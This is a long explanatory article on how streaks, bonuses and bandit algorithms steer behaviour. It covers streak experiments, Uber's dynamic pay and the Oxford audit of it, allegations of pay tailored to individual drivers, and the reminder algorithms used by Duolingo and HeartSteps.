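A streak motivates people while it lasts, but most streaks end. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) examined what happens after a streak ends, in seven experiments with more than 4,000 participants. In one, participants did four strength exercises in a row. The app logged all four for some participants but notified others that it had not logged the last one. When asked what to do next, 66% of those with an intact streak chose another strength exercise, compared with 58% of those with a broken one. Both groups had done the same exercises and knew it, so the difference came from the log.

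Breaking a streak had a larger effect when people blamed themselves for the break and a smaller one when they could repair the streak. Almost half of the participants were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advertisement, to keep or restore a streak, according to *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*, the researchers' own account for a business audience in INSEAD Knowledge.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mostly from interviews. In *Investigating the Role of Situational Disruptors in Engagement with Digital Mental Health Tools* (2025), one participant described forgetting a day or two, seeing that the streak had gone and thinking, "I might as well just like give up the whole thing." That is a poor outcome for an app meant to help people through bad weeks, because people are most likely to miss a day during those weeks.

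Recreational runners seem to cope better. *The dark side of streaking* examined people who had ended long streaks of daily running. Many had kept running for long periods while injured, and some grieved when the streak ended, though others were relieved. Most who were physically able later started a new streak, and others ran three or four days a week.

### Streaks as pay

A streak can also determine what a worker earns. *The Motivating Power of Streaks* reports six experiments with 4,493 people in which pay rose with each consecutive task. In the version that Knowledge at Wharton describes, a worker received one cent, then two, then three, and went back to one after a break in the streak. People did more work under this scheme than for a higher flat rate. They also took fewer breaks in a simulated food-delivery job and a CAPTCHA-solving task, according to Harvard Business Review's *To Motivate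 Workers, Reward Them for "Streaks"* (2025). This benefits employers, but workers do more work at a lower rate, and delivery riders might skip breaks they need.

Sinchaisri tested the idea at a delivery company in Thailand. In July and August 2025, the company rotated four bonus schemes and a period without bonuses across 30 regions outside Bangkok. Each scheme rewarded either hours online or completed orders, and paid either day by day or for a run of qualifying days. All riders in a region switched schemes together, because riders in the same town compete for the same orders and a bonus for some would affect the rest.

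Paying for hours was generally the cheaper way to get riders onto the road, but which scheme was cheaper varied by place and by how active the riders were. Riders' response to a scheme also depended on what the company had offered the week before. The working paper gives no effect sizes and does not report whether streaks did better than daily bonuses, so it does not yet confirm the laboratory result.

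A field experiment with students had more encouraging results. In *Streaks to Success*, Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of highlighting some students' streaks on a learning platform. These students used the platform more than the control group did, and those who took a final test did better in maths. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of students who received only reminders, so the benefit may have come from practising more, whatever prompted it.

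### Whose goal is it?

Defenders of these devices say they help people do what they already want to do. Alixandra Barasch, who ran the broken-streak experiments with Jackie Silverman, calls streaks a "win-win" in an article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2023). People who log an activity are usually trying to achieve something, and the company profits by helping them keep at it. Runners also keep streaks without a company urging them on. Those in *Look, over there! A streaker!* had committed to running at least a mile a day, and they described a growing sense of accomplishment as well as injuries and stress. If people choose to keep streaks on their own, it is hard to call an app exploitative merely for offering them.

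The GitHub data only partly support this defence. About 1,600 of the developers had signed up for challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Some gave up when the counter disappeared, as one would expect if it had been helping them. But many others reached 100 days without it and then stopped before day 105. Their goal ended at 100 days, whereas a streak counter keeps rising and gives users more to lose each day they continue.

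A game can also increase the behaviour an app measures without clearly helping people reach their own goal. *Evaluating the Impact of a Game (Inner Dragon) on User Engagement* reports a randomised trial with 479 users of a quit-smoking app. Adding a game increased the number of days people used the app by 20%. The results for smoking were mixed, with one measure of abstinence favouring the game and another favouring the control group.

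Siddiqui (2026), in *I love Duolingo, but its XP Boosts are driving me mad*, likes Duolingo's daily streak because it helped him build a habit, but resents the app's reward at the end of a lesson. The reward triples his points for the next ten minutes and starts at once, whether or not he has ten minutes. He would happily use it if he could save it for the weekend. This is one man's experience, but it suggests that a useful test of a game element is whether people can set, change or pause the target without a penalty.

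The $330 message does badly by that test, because the driver had not chosen the sum and the app displayed it only when he had decided to go home. Threshold bonuses fall in between. The company chooses the number, but it pays real money, and drivers can work out in advance whether the bonus is worth the petrol. A streak that people can repair by watching an advertisement is harder to defend, because the company earns money by relieving a worry that its own counter created.

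### What an algorithm learned

People designed all these devices. The evidence on how companies refined them points mainly to A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions to different groups of users and a person decides which to keep. The managers who texted drivers while posing as women learned what worked much as a bandit algorithm would, but they did the learning themselves. Queuing the next trip requires software, but the software can follow a fixed rule and doesn't need to learn.

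Automation is easier to see in the size of the reward than in the form of the game element. At the company that Allon and colleagues studied, managers set several benchmark rates, and an algorithm then chose each driver's rate based on recent work history and vehicle type. This personalized the rates, but the researchers did not see how the algorithm worked, and a handwritten formula could do the same. The Thai company also set lower thresholds for less active riders, using predefined tiers.

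A person who reads the results of a test can also reject the option that performed best. Scheiber describes an experiment that consultants ran for Lyft in 2013 to persuade new drivers to move from quiet shifts to busy ones. Some drivers saw how much more they could earn on a Friday night, and others saw how much they were losing by working on a Tuesday morning. The message about losses had the stronger effect, but Lyft decided not to use it. A bandit algorithm choosing between the same two messages, and rewarded for each driver who switched, would have sent the one about losses to nearly everyone.

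## Pay set trip by trip at Uber

Uber drivers could once work out their ordinary pay for themselves, and surge payments and trip bonuses came on top. When Uber started in Britain, it charged passengers for the distance and duration of each trip, kept a fixed percentage of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%, and gave the driver the rest. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pay in London, replacing the calculation by time and distance with an undisclosed formula that sets the driver's pay for each trip. Uber could then adjust all of a driver's pay, not only the surge payments and bonuses.

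### What Uber has disclosed

The change began in October 2020, when Uber started showing drivers an estimated price before they accepted a trip. According to Uber's *Your Guide to Upfront Pricing* (2023), this price depended on the time of day, the expected distance and duration, and any surge. Drivers gained information but also took on some of the risk of delay. Uber raises the pay for traffic only if a trip takes at least 20% and at least ten minutes longer than expected. A driver who spends 34 minutes on a trip that was expected to take 25 gets no extra pay for the additional nine minutes.

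Uber names two of the inputs added in the 2023 update, how far the driver must travel to the pick-up and how busy the destination is. Pay may go up if the passenger is a long way off, and it may go down on a short trip if there are many drivers in the area. The first adjustment is sensible because, under the old rates, a five-minute ride paid the same whether the passenger was around the corner or 15 minutes away, so drivers had good reason to refuse the distant one. Uber said that half a million more trips were taking place outside London, where the change had already begun, and that fewer requests were going without a driver.

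*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) adds the locations, the time of week and year, and the probability that the driver or passenger will cancel. Uber has not published a complete list of factors or the weight of each. It had made a similar change in the United States a year earlier, and there too it said only that the calculation used "several factors", according to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022).

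Dynamic pay also broke the link between what the passenger pays and what the driver earns. With a 25% commission, a £20 fare gave the driver £15 and a £30 fare gave the driver £22.50. Uber now sets the two amounts separately, so it can charge £30 and still pay £15. Its take rate, the share of the fare it keeps, would then be 50%. Drivers cannot easily check the take rate, because Uber removed the fare from their weekly statements and forbids them to ask passengers. One driver who asked learned that the passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Around the end of 2024 Uber began showing drivers its average take rate on their trips for the week, but it still doesn't show the rate for each trip.

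In the week the system arrived, the drivers' union ADCU called on the Mayor of London to ban it. No one outside Uber could yet measure its effects.

### An audit from Uber's own records

Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford got their data through requests made under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This European law, which Britain kept in its own version after Brexit, lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers' data rights, made the requests on behalf of drivers who signed up, and Uber typically sent back 40 to 45 files per request. The resulting dataset covers 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

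The Oxford team had payment data, whereas the auditors of surge pricing had to infer trips from cars disappearing from the app. A workshop with 15 drivers helped the team decide what to measure, including the time drivers spent waiting.

Uber and its drivers disagree about whether waiting counts as work. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available. Uber still pays only from when a driver accepts a trip until the drop-off. The researchers therefore calculated hourly pay both with and without waiting time.

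| Measure | Before dynamic pay | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Median take rate | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per driver hour on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures cover the year before and the year after the change. They are adjusted for inflation but not for fuel, insurance and other costs. The surplus is what remains of the fares after Uber pays the driver. The surplus figures cover two periods, January 2020 to February 2022 and March 2023 to October 2024.

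Hourly pay fell by 14%, or £3.14, with waiting time included and by 3% without it. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on trips or on the way to passengers before the change and about 53% after it. If that share had stayed at 60%, hourly pay including waiting time would have fallen to about £21.50. Longer waits therefore account for about £2.50 of the £3.14 drop, and lower pay for the work itself accounts for the rest.

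That matters for deciding what to blame. Drivers at the workshop complained that Uber had recruited thousands of newcomers, and more drivers sharing the same trips would wait longer under any pay formula. Recruitment costs Uber little, since it doesn't pay drivers for waiting. But dynamic pay could also have lengthened the waits, for example if higher fares put passengers off. Binns and colleagues say they cannot separate its effect from changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers. Their comparison of the periods before and after February 2023, when the system reached London, is also complicated by the fact that Uber says some drivers elsewhere were already on it.

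The sample may not be typical either. Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and those who ask a campaign group to obtain their data are more likely to have a grievance. The volunteers were also somewhat younger than private-hire drivers overall. This matters more for estimates of how much drivers earn than for the trend in their pay, because the records follow the same drivers over several years.

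### Who lost, and where the money went

To follow the same people through the change, the researchers looked at the 114 drivers with data for every month from February 2022 to February 2024. Their average hourly pay, counting waiting time, fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The decline was widespread, with 93 drivers earning less per hour and 21 earning more. Binns and colleagues describe it as larger than the fall across all drivers, which makes sense only if these figures, unlike those in the table, are not adjusted for inflation.

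They compared drivers who lost pay with drivers who did not, and found no clear difference in hours worked or years of experience. Drivers whose pay did not fall tended to accept more of the trips they were offered and to receive about 76% of the fare on more of their trips, but both differences were small.

The take rate is harder to interpret because its mean did not change. Uber says its cut has stayed at around 25%, and the records support this on average across trips. The median rose to 29%, but a minority of trips with very low take rates kept the mean down. For example, if Uber keeps 29% of four fares and 9% of a fifth, the median take rate is 29% and the mean is 25%. On some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

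The amount Uber keeps can also grow while its average percentage cut per trip stays stable. Suppose Uber takes 5% of a £10 fare and 45% of a £40 fare. The average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber has kept £18.50 out of £50, or 37%. The Oxford team found that Uber did take a larger share of the fare on trips with higher fares per minute, and that drivers also earned less per minute in pounds on those trips.

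This helps to explain how Uber's surplus per driver hour could rise by 38%. That figure deserves some caution because the earlier period includes the pandemic and the researchers do not say they adjusted the amounts for inflation, which was high in those years. They also calculated take rates from the full fare, even when Uber had given the passenger a discount. Uber's own weekly figures are lower because it subtracts these discounts and the charges it passes on to others.

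GPA's *Uber drivers' earnings cut after changes to 'dynamic pricing' algorithm* quotes an Uber spokesperson who said that UK drivers had taken home over £1 billion between January and March, more than they had a year earlier. Uber's public response did not address hourly pay, which can fall while total earnings rise if there are more drivers or they work longer hours.

### Could drivers still predict their pay?

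A driver who knows roughly what an airport run pays at six in the morning can decide whether to get up for it. Binns and colleagues tested whether such knowledge was still useful by training statistical models on one year's trips and using them to predict pay in another year. The models used more than 60 facts about each trip, including its distance, duration and time of day. The researchers scored each model by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average pay for every trip, and below 0 for predictions worse than that.

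| Year of the trips used for training | Predicting 2022 | Predicting 2023 | Predicting 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 2019 | 0.40 | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| 2021 | 0.84 | −20.14 | 0.43 |
| 2022 | 0.86 | −54.02 | −0.22 |
| 2023 | – | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The model trained on 2021 data predicted 2022 pay well, but the model trained on 2022 data failed completely to predict 2023 pay. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' years of experience may no longer have helped them. They add that a model trained on data from after the change predicts pay well, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern if Uber keeps it unchanged for long enough.

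The rest of the table does not fit this conclusion well. A model trained on trips from 2017, when Uber still paid by time and distance, predicted pay in 2023 and 2024 about as well as it had in 2022. If dynamic pay had made older trips useless for predicting pay, the 2017 model should have failed too. Scores as low as −54 usually mean that a model made some enormous errors, which can happen when a field in the records changes meaning. The researchers themselves found that the field for the passenger's fare held something else between February 2022 and February 2023. That alone would not explain every low score, but it makes the collapse in 2023 weak evidence about what drivers experienced. Drivers may still be right that pay had become harder to guess, since a driver deciding whether to go out does not yet know which trips will come.

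### The lowest offer a driver will accept

The audit covers average pay. A more serious allegation is that platforms tailor pay to each worker, which the law professor Veena Dubal calls algorithmic wage discrimination. In a draft paper from January 2023, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses 'behavioural patterns'*, she argued that firms can use detailed data to give workers different and unpredictable hourly pay, "perhaps as little as the system determines that they may be willing to accept". Workers can only guess why they earn what they do.

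A contextual bandit, the kind of algorithm that learned which users of the exercise app respond to guilt, could do this without anyone at the company intending it. Suppose a passenger is paying £16, the system can offer a driver £8 or £10, and its reward is whatever the company keeps. One driver is behind on the rent and accepts 80% of £8 offers and 90% of £10 offers. The company keeps £8 when the driver accepts the lower offer and £6 when the driver accepts the higher one, so the offers bring in £6.40 and £5.40 on average. Another driver, who has savings, accepts only 20% of £8 offers but 80% of £10 offers, so the averages are £1.60 and £4.80. After enough trips, the system would offer the first driver £8 and the second £10 for the same work, based only on which offers each had accepted and without any record of their finances.

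This would be learned steering, but not necessarily learned exploitation in the sense used here, which requires a weakness in how people decide. A driver who takes £8 because the alternative is nothing may be making a sound decision in a bad position. It would come closer to exploitation if drivers accepted low offers because they underestimated what each mile costs them in fuel and wear. Dubal objects to the control a firm gains when it can calculate what each worker will accept and the worker cannot see the calculation, whether or not drivers make such mistakes.

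### Evidence for and against fitted offers

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, gave the most suggestive evidence on a call with investors in February 2024. He said that Uber had moved from flat rates for time and distance to an estimate for every trip "based on the driver". He described the company's focus as "offering the right trip, at the right price, to the right driver", using drivers' preferences or "behavioural patterns". He also said that having more of these estimates than anyone else would let Uber's algorithms learn more than its rivals' could.

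Uber told Computer Weekly that he had meant drivers' preferences, not individual prices, and that it was "categorically false" to say that the algorithm used personal data to set fares. In January 2023, it had told Dubal that it did not consider a driver's acceptance rate, total earnings or previous trips when calculating fares. It also denied tailoring fares to the least that each driver would accept.

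Khosrowshahi's examples support the company's reading. He talked about drivers who like long trips and drivers who avoid the suburbs. Sending people the trips they prefer could benefit everyone. But matching can affect pay just as pricing can. If a system learned that one driver rarely refuses badly paid trips and sent that driver more of them, the driver's hourly pay would fall even if each trip paid every driver the same.

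Workers' accounts are mixed. Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay*, a report for Britain's Trades Union Congress with testimony from 11 workers, claims that different workers *may* get different rates for the same job. A former driver from Lille told Swissinfo, in *Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland*, that people who rejected too many rides received fewer offers. If he is right, drivers who refuse trips get less work, not lower pay per trip. The transport analyst Hubert Horan, whom Computer Weekly also cites, asserts that Uber tailors payments to individual drivers. His figures show Uber keeping 28% of gross revenue in early 2023, up from 21% in late 2021. Uber could have increased its share by paying every driver less, so the figures do not show whether it pays drivers differently.

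The Oxford records could have contained signs of fitted offers, but Binns and colleagues did not test whether a driver's offers follow that driver's past acceptances. Two of their results bear on the question indirectly. If Uber gave worse offers to drivers who accept readily, those drivers should have lost the most pay, yet drivers whose pay held up accepted slightly more trips. This is only weak evidence against the allegation, because drivers who accept more trips also spend less time waiting, which helps their pay. Facts about the trip also explained 86% of the variation in pay in 2023 and 89% in 2024, about as much as in 2018 and 2019, so who was driving cannot have become a major influence on pay. It could still have a modest influence, because most of the variation is between short and long trips, and paying one driver 10% less than another for identical trips would barely change those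 percentages.

American data projects run by and for workers also leave open whether platforms tailor pay to the individual. Dana Calacci and Alex Pentland worked with non-profit worker groups on a calculator that let people delivering for Shipt, a grocery delivery service, pool records of their pay. Binns and colleagues compare their results with that project, which found that a new pay algorithm affected some workers quite differently from others. An impersonal formula can also do that, for example by shifting money from long jobs to short ones, so that people who mostly do long jobs lose. FairFare, a later project by Calacci and others, collects US ride-hailing drivers' data to estimate Uber's take rate. The take rate shows how a fare is split, but not whether another driver would have received a different offer. FairFare also influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers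 the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept.

Finding out whether Uber tailors pay to individual drivers would require comparing offers to different drivers for the same trip at the same moment. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* made a similar comparison for passengers and found that Uber and Lyft quoted people very different prices for the same journeys. It did not examine drivers' pay, which the companies may calculate separately.

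Uber's denial also leaves open a version of the practice that needs no personal data. The company told Computer Weekly that its system looks for "the best price to appeal to the drivers in the area". Suppose each driver in a district independently has a 30% chance of accepting a poor offer. The chance that at least one accepts is 30% with one driver nearby, 83% with five and 97% with ten. A system could therefore learn to pay less wherever idle drivers gather. Uber says in its guide that pay may be lower on short trips when many drivers are around, but it doesn't say whether a person wrote that adjustment or the system learned it.

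### The Amsterdam case and the Dutch fine

Drivers have now taken the dispute to court. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025) announced a formal letter from Worker Info Exchange International demanding that Uber stop using dynamic pay. Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action at the Amsterdam District Court in September 2026. La Nación's *Conductores de Uber de Europa llevan ante la justicia el sistema* reports that it claims to represent thousands of drivers, who come from Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*.

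The claim, based on data protection law, alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates work through automated decisions that significantly affect drivers, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. It also alleges that Uber unlawfully used drivers' data to train its algorithms and sent data outside the EU without proper safeguards. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* further alleges that Uber used past data to allocate work and set pay so as to maximise its own profits. Uber has "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026).

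The consultancy Oxera, which the claimant commissioned, estimates that dynamic pay has cost affected UK drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and Dutch drivers €7,500 a year since 2022. Its estimate of the fall in hourly pay in Britain, £3.44 after inflation, is close to the Oxford figure, but the two are not fully independent because Worker Info Exchange also supplied the Oxford data. A commercial funder is paying for the case and can take up to 25% of any compensation. None of this makes the estimates wrong, but Uber will have good reason to contest them.

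The action followed a fine of €824,990,000 that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. The fine concerned the automated deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, not pay, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the case. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the incidents dated from 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal, arguing that its policies include human review and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

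An earlier ruling on pay may help the drivers more. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber could protect its trade secrets but had to explain which factors determine its fare decisions and how much weight each carries. Worker Info Exchange says Uber has never properly done so, and the new action asks the court to make the company show how it calculates pay. A full explanation would show whether drivers' past acceptances affect their pay.

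## Timed prompts at Duolingo and in HeartSteps

The language-learning app Duolingo has published the algorithm that chose its reminders in 2020. Its engineers Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles described it in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, and Duolingo released records of 200 million reminders with the paper. The researchers behind HeartSteps, an app that learns when to suggest a walk, have also published their algorithm. Both systems send short messages that people can ignore, and both adjust to what people do next. HeartSteps also accounts for how tiresome its prompts become, which Duolingo's algorithm does only in part.

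### How Duolingo picked a reminder

Duolingo's staff write reminders as templates, such as "Time for [language]", and try each new one on a small number of learners before adding it to the pool. Software previously picked templates from this pool at random, according to Duolingo's *hi its duo the ai behind the meme*. The company replaced the random choice with a bandit algorithm that chooses among the templates. The reward is 1 if the learner completes a lesson within two hours of the reminder and 0 if not.

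An ordinary bandit would have had two problems. First, some templates suit only some learners. A reminder about a streak wager, in which a learner bets in-app currency on keeping a streak going, makes sense only for someone who has placed the bet. Such learners are keen and would often have practised anyway, so the template would look effective whatever its wording. Second, learners respond better to a reminder they have not seen before, but a bandit that found the best template would send it day after day.

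The algorithm deals with both problems in four steps:

1. Rules written by people remove every template that does not apply to this learner today. The paper's title calls these options "sleeping".
2. Each remaining template has a score, s = (p₁ − p₀) / p₀. Among past cases in which the template was eligible, p₁ is the share of learners who completed a lesson after receiving it, and p₀ is the share who did so after receiving a different one.
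3. The algorithm subtracts a penalty if this learner has seen the template recently: s* = s − γ × 0.5^(d/h). Here d is the number of days since the learner last saw it, γ is the full penalty, and h is the number of days in which the penalty halves. A template therefore "recovers" with rest. Duolingo took the shape of this curve from its model of how people forget words.
4. The algorithm picks at random, giving each template a chance proportional to e^(s*/T). T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature makes the top template a near-certain choice, and a high one makes the chances more equal.

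The score in step 2 is a fair comparison because it includes only people who could have received the template. But as the algorithm starts to send some templates more often than others, its reminders are no longer an even sample. It has to give more weight to the cases it was unlikely to choose, or the averages will become biased.

### One day's choice

Suppose the pool holds four templates and today's learner has no streak wager. The full penalty is 0.03, with a half-life of ten days, and the temperature is 0.01. All the numbers in this example are invented.

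| Template | Lesson rate: this one sent / another sent | Score | Last seen | Penalty | Adjusted score | Chance today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.4% / 10.0% | 0.040 | yesterday | 0.0280 | 0.0120 | 46% |
| B | 10.2% / 10.0% | 0.020 | 20 days ago | 0.0075 | 0.0125 | 49% |
| C | 9.9% / 10.0% | −0.010 | never | 0 | −0.0100 | 5% |
| D (streak wager) | 30.9% / 30.0% | 0.030 | never | – | – | not eligible |

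Template D has by far the highest lesson rate, but mostly because of who is eligible for it, and its score is lower than A's. Template A is the best of the four. Without the penalty for having gone out yesterday, A would have about an 88% chance of being chosen, but with it, B is slightly ahead. If B goes out today, A's chance rises to 83% tomorrow.

People wrote the templates, the eligibility rules and the form of the penalty. The algorithm learned the scores, and through them how often to send each template. It did not choose when to send a template or whether to send one at all, because sending nothing was not one of the options.

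### What Duolingo gained and what it did not measure

Yancey and Settles report that the bandit raised the number of daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. For every 1,000 people who would have used the app on a given day, five more did. If the 2% is also relative, as such figures usually are, a retention rate of 40% would rise to 40.8%. These effects are small, but the bandit changed only the choice among reminders that had already passed a test, and Duolingo sends millions of reminders a day. The company says the bandit worked especially well on new learners and brought back tens of thousands of them.

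The reminder template "Time for [language]" did very well with people learning Chinese, but was usually not the best choice for people learning English. Duolingo doesn't explain the difference, and the algorithm could choose templates without an explanation. The template is neutral, which is mildly reassuring given that Duolingo's own blog jokes that users have "probably felt a bit guilty" when they swiped a reminder away. But one template is too little evidence to show whether reminders that provoke guilt generally worked well or badly.

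The reward depends only on whether the learner completes a lesson, so rushing through the easiest one to stop the reminders counts the same as mastering the past tense. Yancey and Settles measured use of the app but did not test whether people learned more of the language, found the reminders annoying or later regretted the time they spent. The retention figure is some evidence that the reminders did not drive away large numbers of new users, since that would have lowered it, but it also counts people who stay only because they feel bad about stopping.

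### A trial that starts again five times a day

The HeartSteps researchers began with a different question, whether a prompt has any effect at all. They used a micro-randomized trial, in which the same person is repeatedly randomized to receive a prompt or not. An ordinary randomized trial would give the app to half the participants and compare the two groups at the end, which would show whether the app as a whole works but not whether a particular prompt made anyone walk.

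The first HeartSteps trial had five decision points a day for six weeks, at times the participants had chosen. At each one, the app sent a suggestion with a probability of 0.6. Half of the suggestions were to take a walk, and the other half were "antisedentary" suggestions to stand up or stretch. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) puts the total at 7,770 decision points for 37 people. Each person supplied 210 small experiments and served as their own comparison, so the trial could detect more than most studies of its size.

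The researchers then compared the steps people took in the half hour after a suggestion with the steps they took when chance had decided against one. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019), which counts 44 participants, reports these results:

| Suggestion, compared with none | Extra steps in 30 minutes, at the start | Extra steps, average over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
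| Either kind | 167 (+66%) | 35 (+14%) |
| Walking | 271 (+107%) | 59 (+24%) |
| Antisedentary | – | no detectable effect |

The average effect for both kinds together narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the average for walking suggestions alone met it. More importantly, the effect faded. A walking suggestion more than doubled people's steps at first, but its average effect over the six weeks was less than a quarter of that. A two-week trial would have made the app look far more effective than it was. The half-hour window can also miss later changes, since someone who walks at three o'clock because of a prompt may skip the walk they would have taken at five.

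### An allowance for burden

The second version of HeartSteps, for people with mildly raised blood pressure, learned when to send walking suggestions. According to *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019), a prompt tends to help right away but do harm later, because people get used to prompts or tired of them. A bandit algorithm that considers only a prompt's effect over the next half hour will therefore send too many.

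The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the 30 minutes after a decision point, so going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The algorithm estimates how much a suggestion would add to this reward, given the person's location, how much they have been using the app, how variable their activity has been at that time of day, and how many prompts they have had lately. It learns separately for each person, starting from what the first trial found and updating its estimates every night.

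Liao and colleagues represent burden with a running total they call the dosage. At each decision point, the app multiplies the old total by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent the person any suggestion since the previous decision point. Each prompt's contribution halves in a little under three days. The dosage would stay around 4 for someone who got one prompt a day, and would climb towards 20 for someone who got one at every decision point.

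From the dosage x, the algorithm works out a threshold η(x), which is its estimate of how much reward a prompt now would cost later. It then sends the suggestion with this probability:

P(send) = P(benefit now > η(x))

Suppose the algorithm estimates the immediate benefit of a prompt at 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the person has had few prompts and the threshold η is 0.05, the probability that the benefit exceeds η is 89%. That probability falls to 60% when more prompts have raised η to 0.25, and to 11% when a week of constant prompting has raised it to 0.55, even though the estimated benefit is the same. Setting η to zero would turn the system back into a plain bandit.

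This lets the algorithm look further ahead without full reinforcement learning, which needs more data than one person can supply before losing interest. However, its model of the future is crude, because it assumes that a prompt affects later rewards only by raising the dosage. The researchers used simulations to tune how far ahead the algorithm looks. In tests on the first trial's data, the best setting gave a reward one day later 59% of the weight of an immediate one. The resulting algorithm collected more reward than a plain bandit for 29 of 37 simulated users. These users were simulated from the first trial's data, so the result depends on how well a model based on six weeks of behavior describes people over three months.

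The app also sent antisedentary messages under a separate limit. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the app checked every five minutes whether a person was sedentary, meaning that they had taken fewer than 150 steps in the last 40 minutes. To limit the burden on participants, the researchers set an average of 1.5 messages a day, or 0.5 in each four-hour block. If they knew that a person would be sedentary at 20 of a block's 48 checks, they could send a message at each of those 20 with a probability of 0.5 / 20, or 2.5%. They could not know the number in advance, so an algorithm forecast it as the day went on. Over more than 9,000 days of data, the algorithm met the limit on average across participants, though not for every individual. The app sent no message to anyone who had received a notification in the past hour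 or had switched on its do-not-disturb setting.

### Why the algorithm may never be certain

In their 2019 design, Liao and colleagues kept the probability of a walking suggestion between 10% and 80%. For the trial that followed, *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the limits as 20% and 80%. Under these limits, the 89% in the example above would become 80% and the 11% would become 20%.

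The limits on the prompt probability make later analysis possible. If the app always prompted a person who was at home in the evening, analysts could not learn what that person does then without a prompt. To correct for uneven chances, they weight each observation by one divided by the probability of the choice the app made. When a prompt has an 80% chance, each occasion without one counts as five. At 99%, it would count as a hundred, and a single unusual evening could change the result. The limits also make the algorithm keep trying both options, so it can detect when a person's behavior changes.

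Prompts can also burden the person who receives them. In a pilot with eight people, one participant showed no sign of benefit, and the algorithm's estimate of the effect fell below zero, but it still sent prompts on 20% to 40% of the occasions when it could. Another participant responded well until about 10 July, but the probability of a prompt did not start to fall until about 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that the first person was probably getting too many prompts and that the algorithm's allowance for burden reacted too slowly, and they began revising the algorithm.

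Seven of the eight pilot participants walked more once the suggestions began, after the first week, and the average gain was 125 steps per half hour. This is weak evidence that the prompts worked, because the pilot had no control group and people who have just joined a study of physical activity may walk more anyway.

Ghosh and colleagues later tested whether the algorithm had adapted to individuals in the 91-user trial. A random algorithm can produce patterns that look like learning, so they reran it 500 times on simulated versions of the same users for whom prompts had no effect, and counted how often convincing patterns appeared by chance. In the real data, the algorithm had predicted a benefit from prompting on at least 90% of days for 17 of the 63 users with enough data. None of the 500 simulations had as many. The algorithm had also learned to treat people differently according to their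 location and how variable their activity was. But the apparent effect of app use, which the designers had expected to matter, was no greater than chance would produce. This is good evidence that the algorithm learned something about people, but it does not show that users walked more than they would have with prompts on a fixed schedule.

### The two systems compared

| | Duolingo's reminders | HeartSteps' walking suggestions |
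|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm decides | Which template to send | Whether to send a suggestion now |
| Reward | A lesson within two hours | Steps in the next 30 minutes |
| Allowance for burden | A penalty for repeating the same template | A running total of all recent prompts |
| Who set the goal | The company, for people who had chosen to study a language | Researchers, for people who had joined a study of physical activity |
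| Consent | Use of the app | Enrolment in a clinical trial |
| What was recorded | Template, lesson within two hours, other details of the reminder | Steps, location, temperature, app use, prompts and their probabilities |

The difference in how the two systems handle burden matters most for people who are tired of reminders altogether. Duolingo's penalty makes the algorithm rotate its messages, so a learner still gets a reminder, but a different one. HeartSteps can respond by not sending prompts.

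Neither system let users define success. Someone who wanted to study Spanish only at weekends counted as a failure from Monday to Friday, and a participant who responded to a walking suggestion by going for a swim would probably have scored badly. Still, both systems rewarded something close to what most users came for. The Uber driver who tried to log off $10 short of $330 was steered towards a goal much further from what he wanted.

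Consent was more specific in HeartSteps than at Duolingo. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* reports that in a related year-long trial, a university ethics board approved the consent procedure before anyone enrolled, and the researchers interviewed and paid participants at the end. Interviews can reveal annoyance or regret that a step counter can't detect. Duolingo describes "Test everything" as one of its operating principles, but its account doesn't mention asking learners if they wanted to be part of a test. Learners could turn the reminders off. HeartSteps did, however, track participants' locations, which Duolingo's reminder algorithm didn't use, because a system needs more information about people to leave them alone at the right moments.

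### Learned reminders for thousands of Fitbit users

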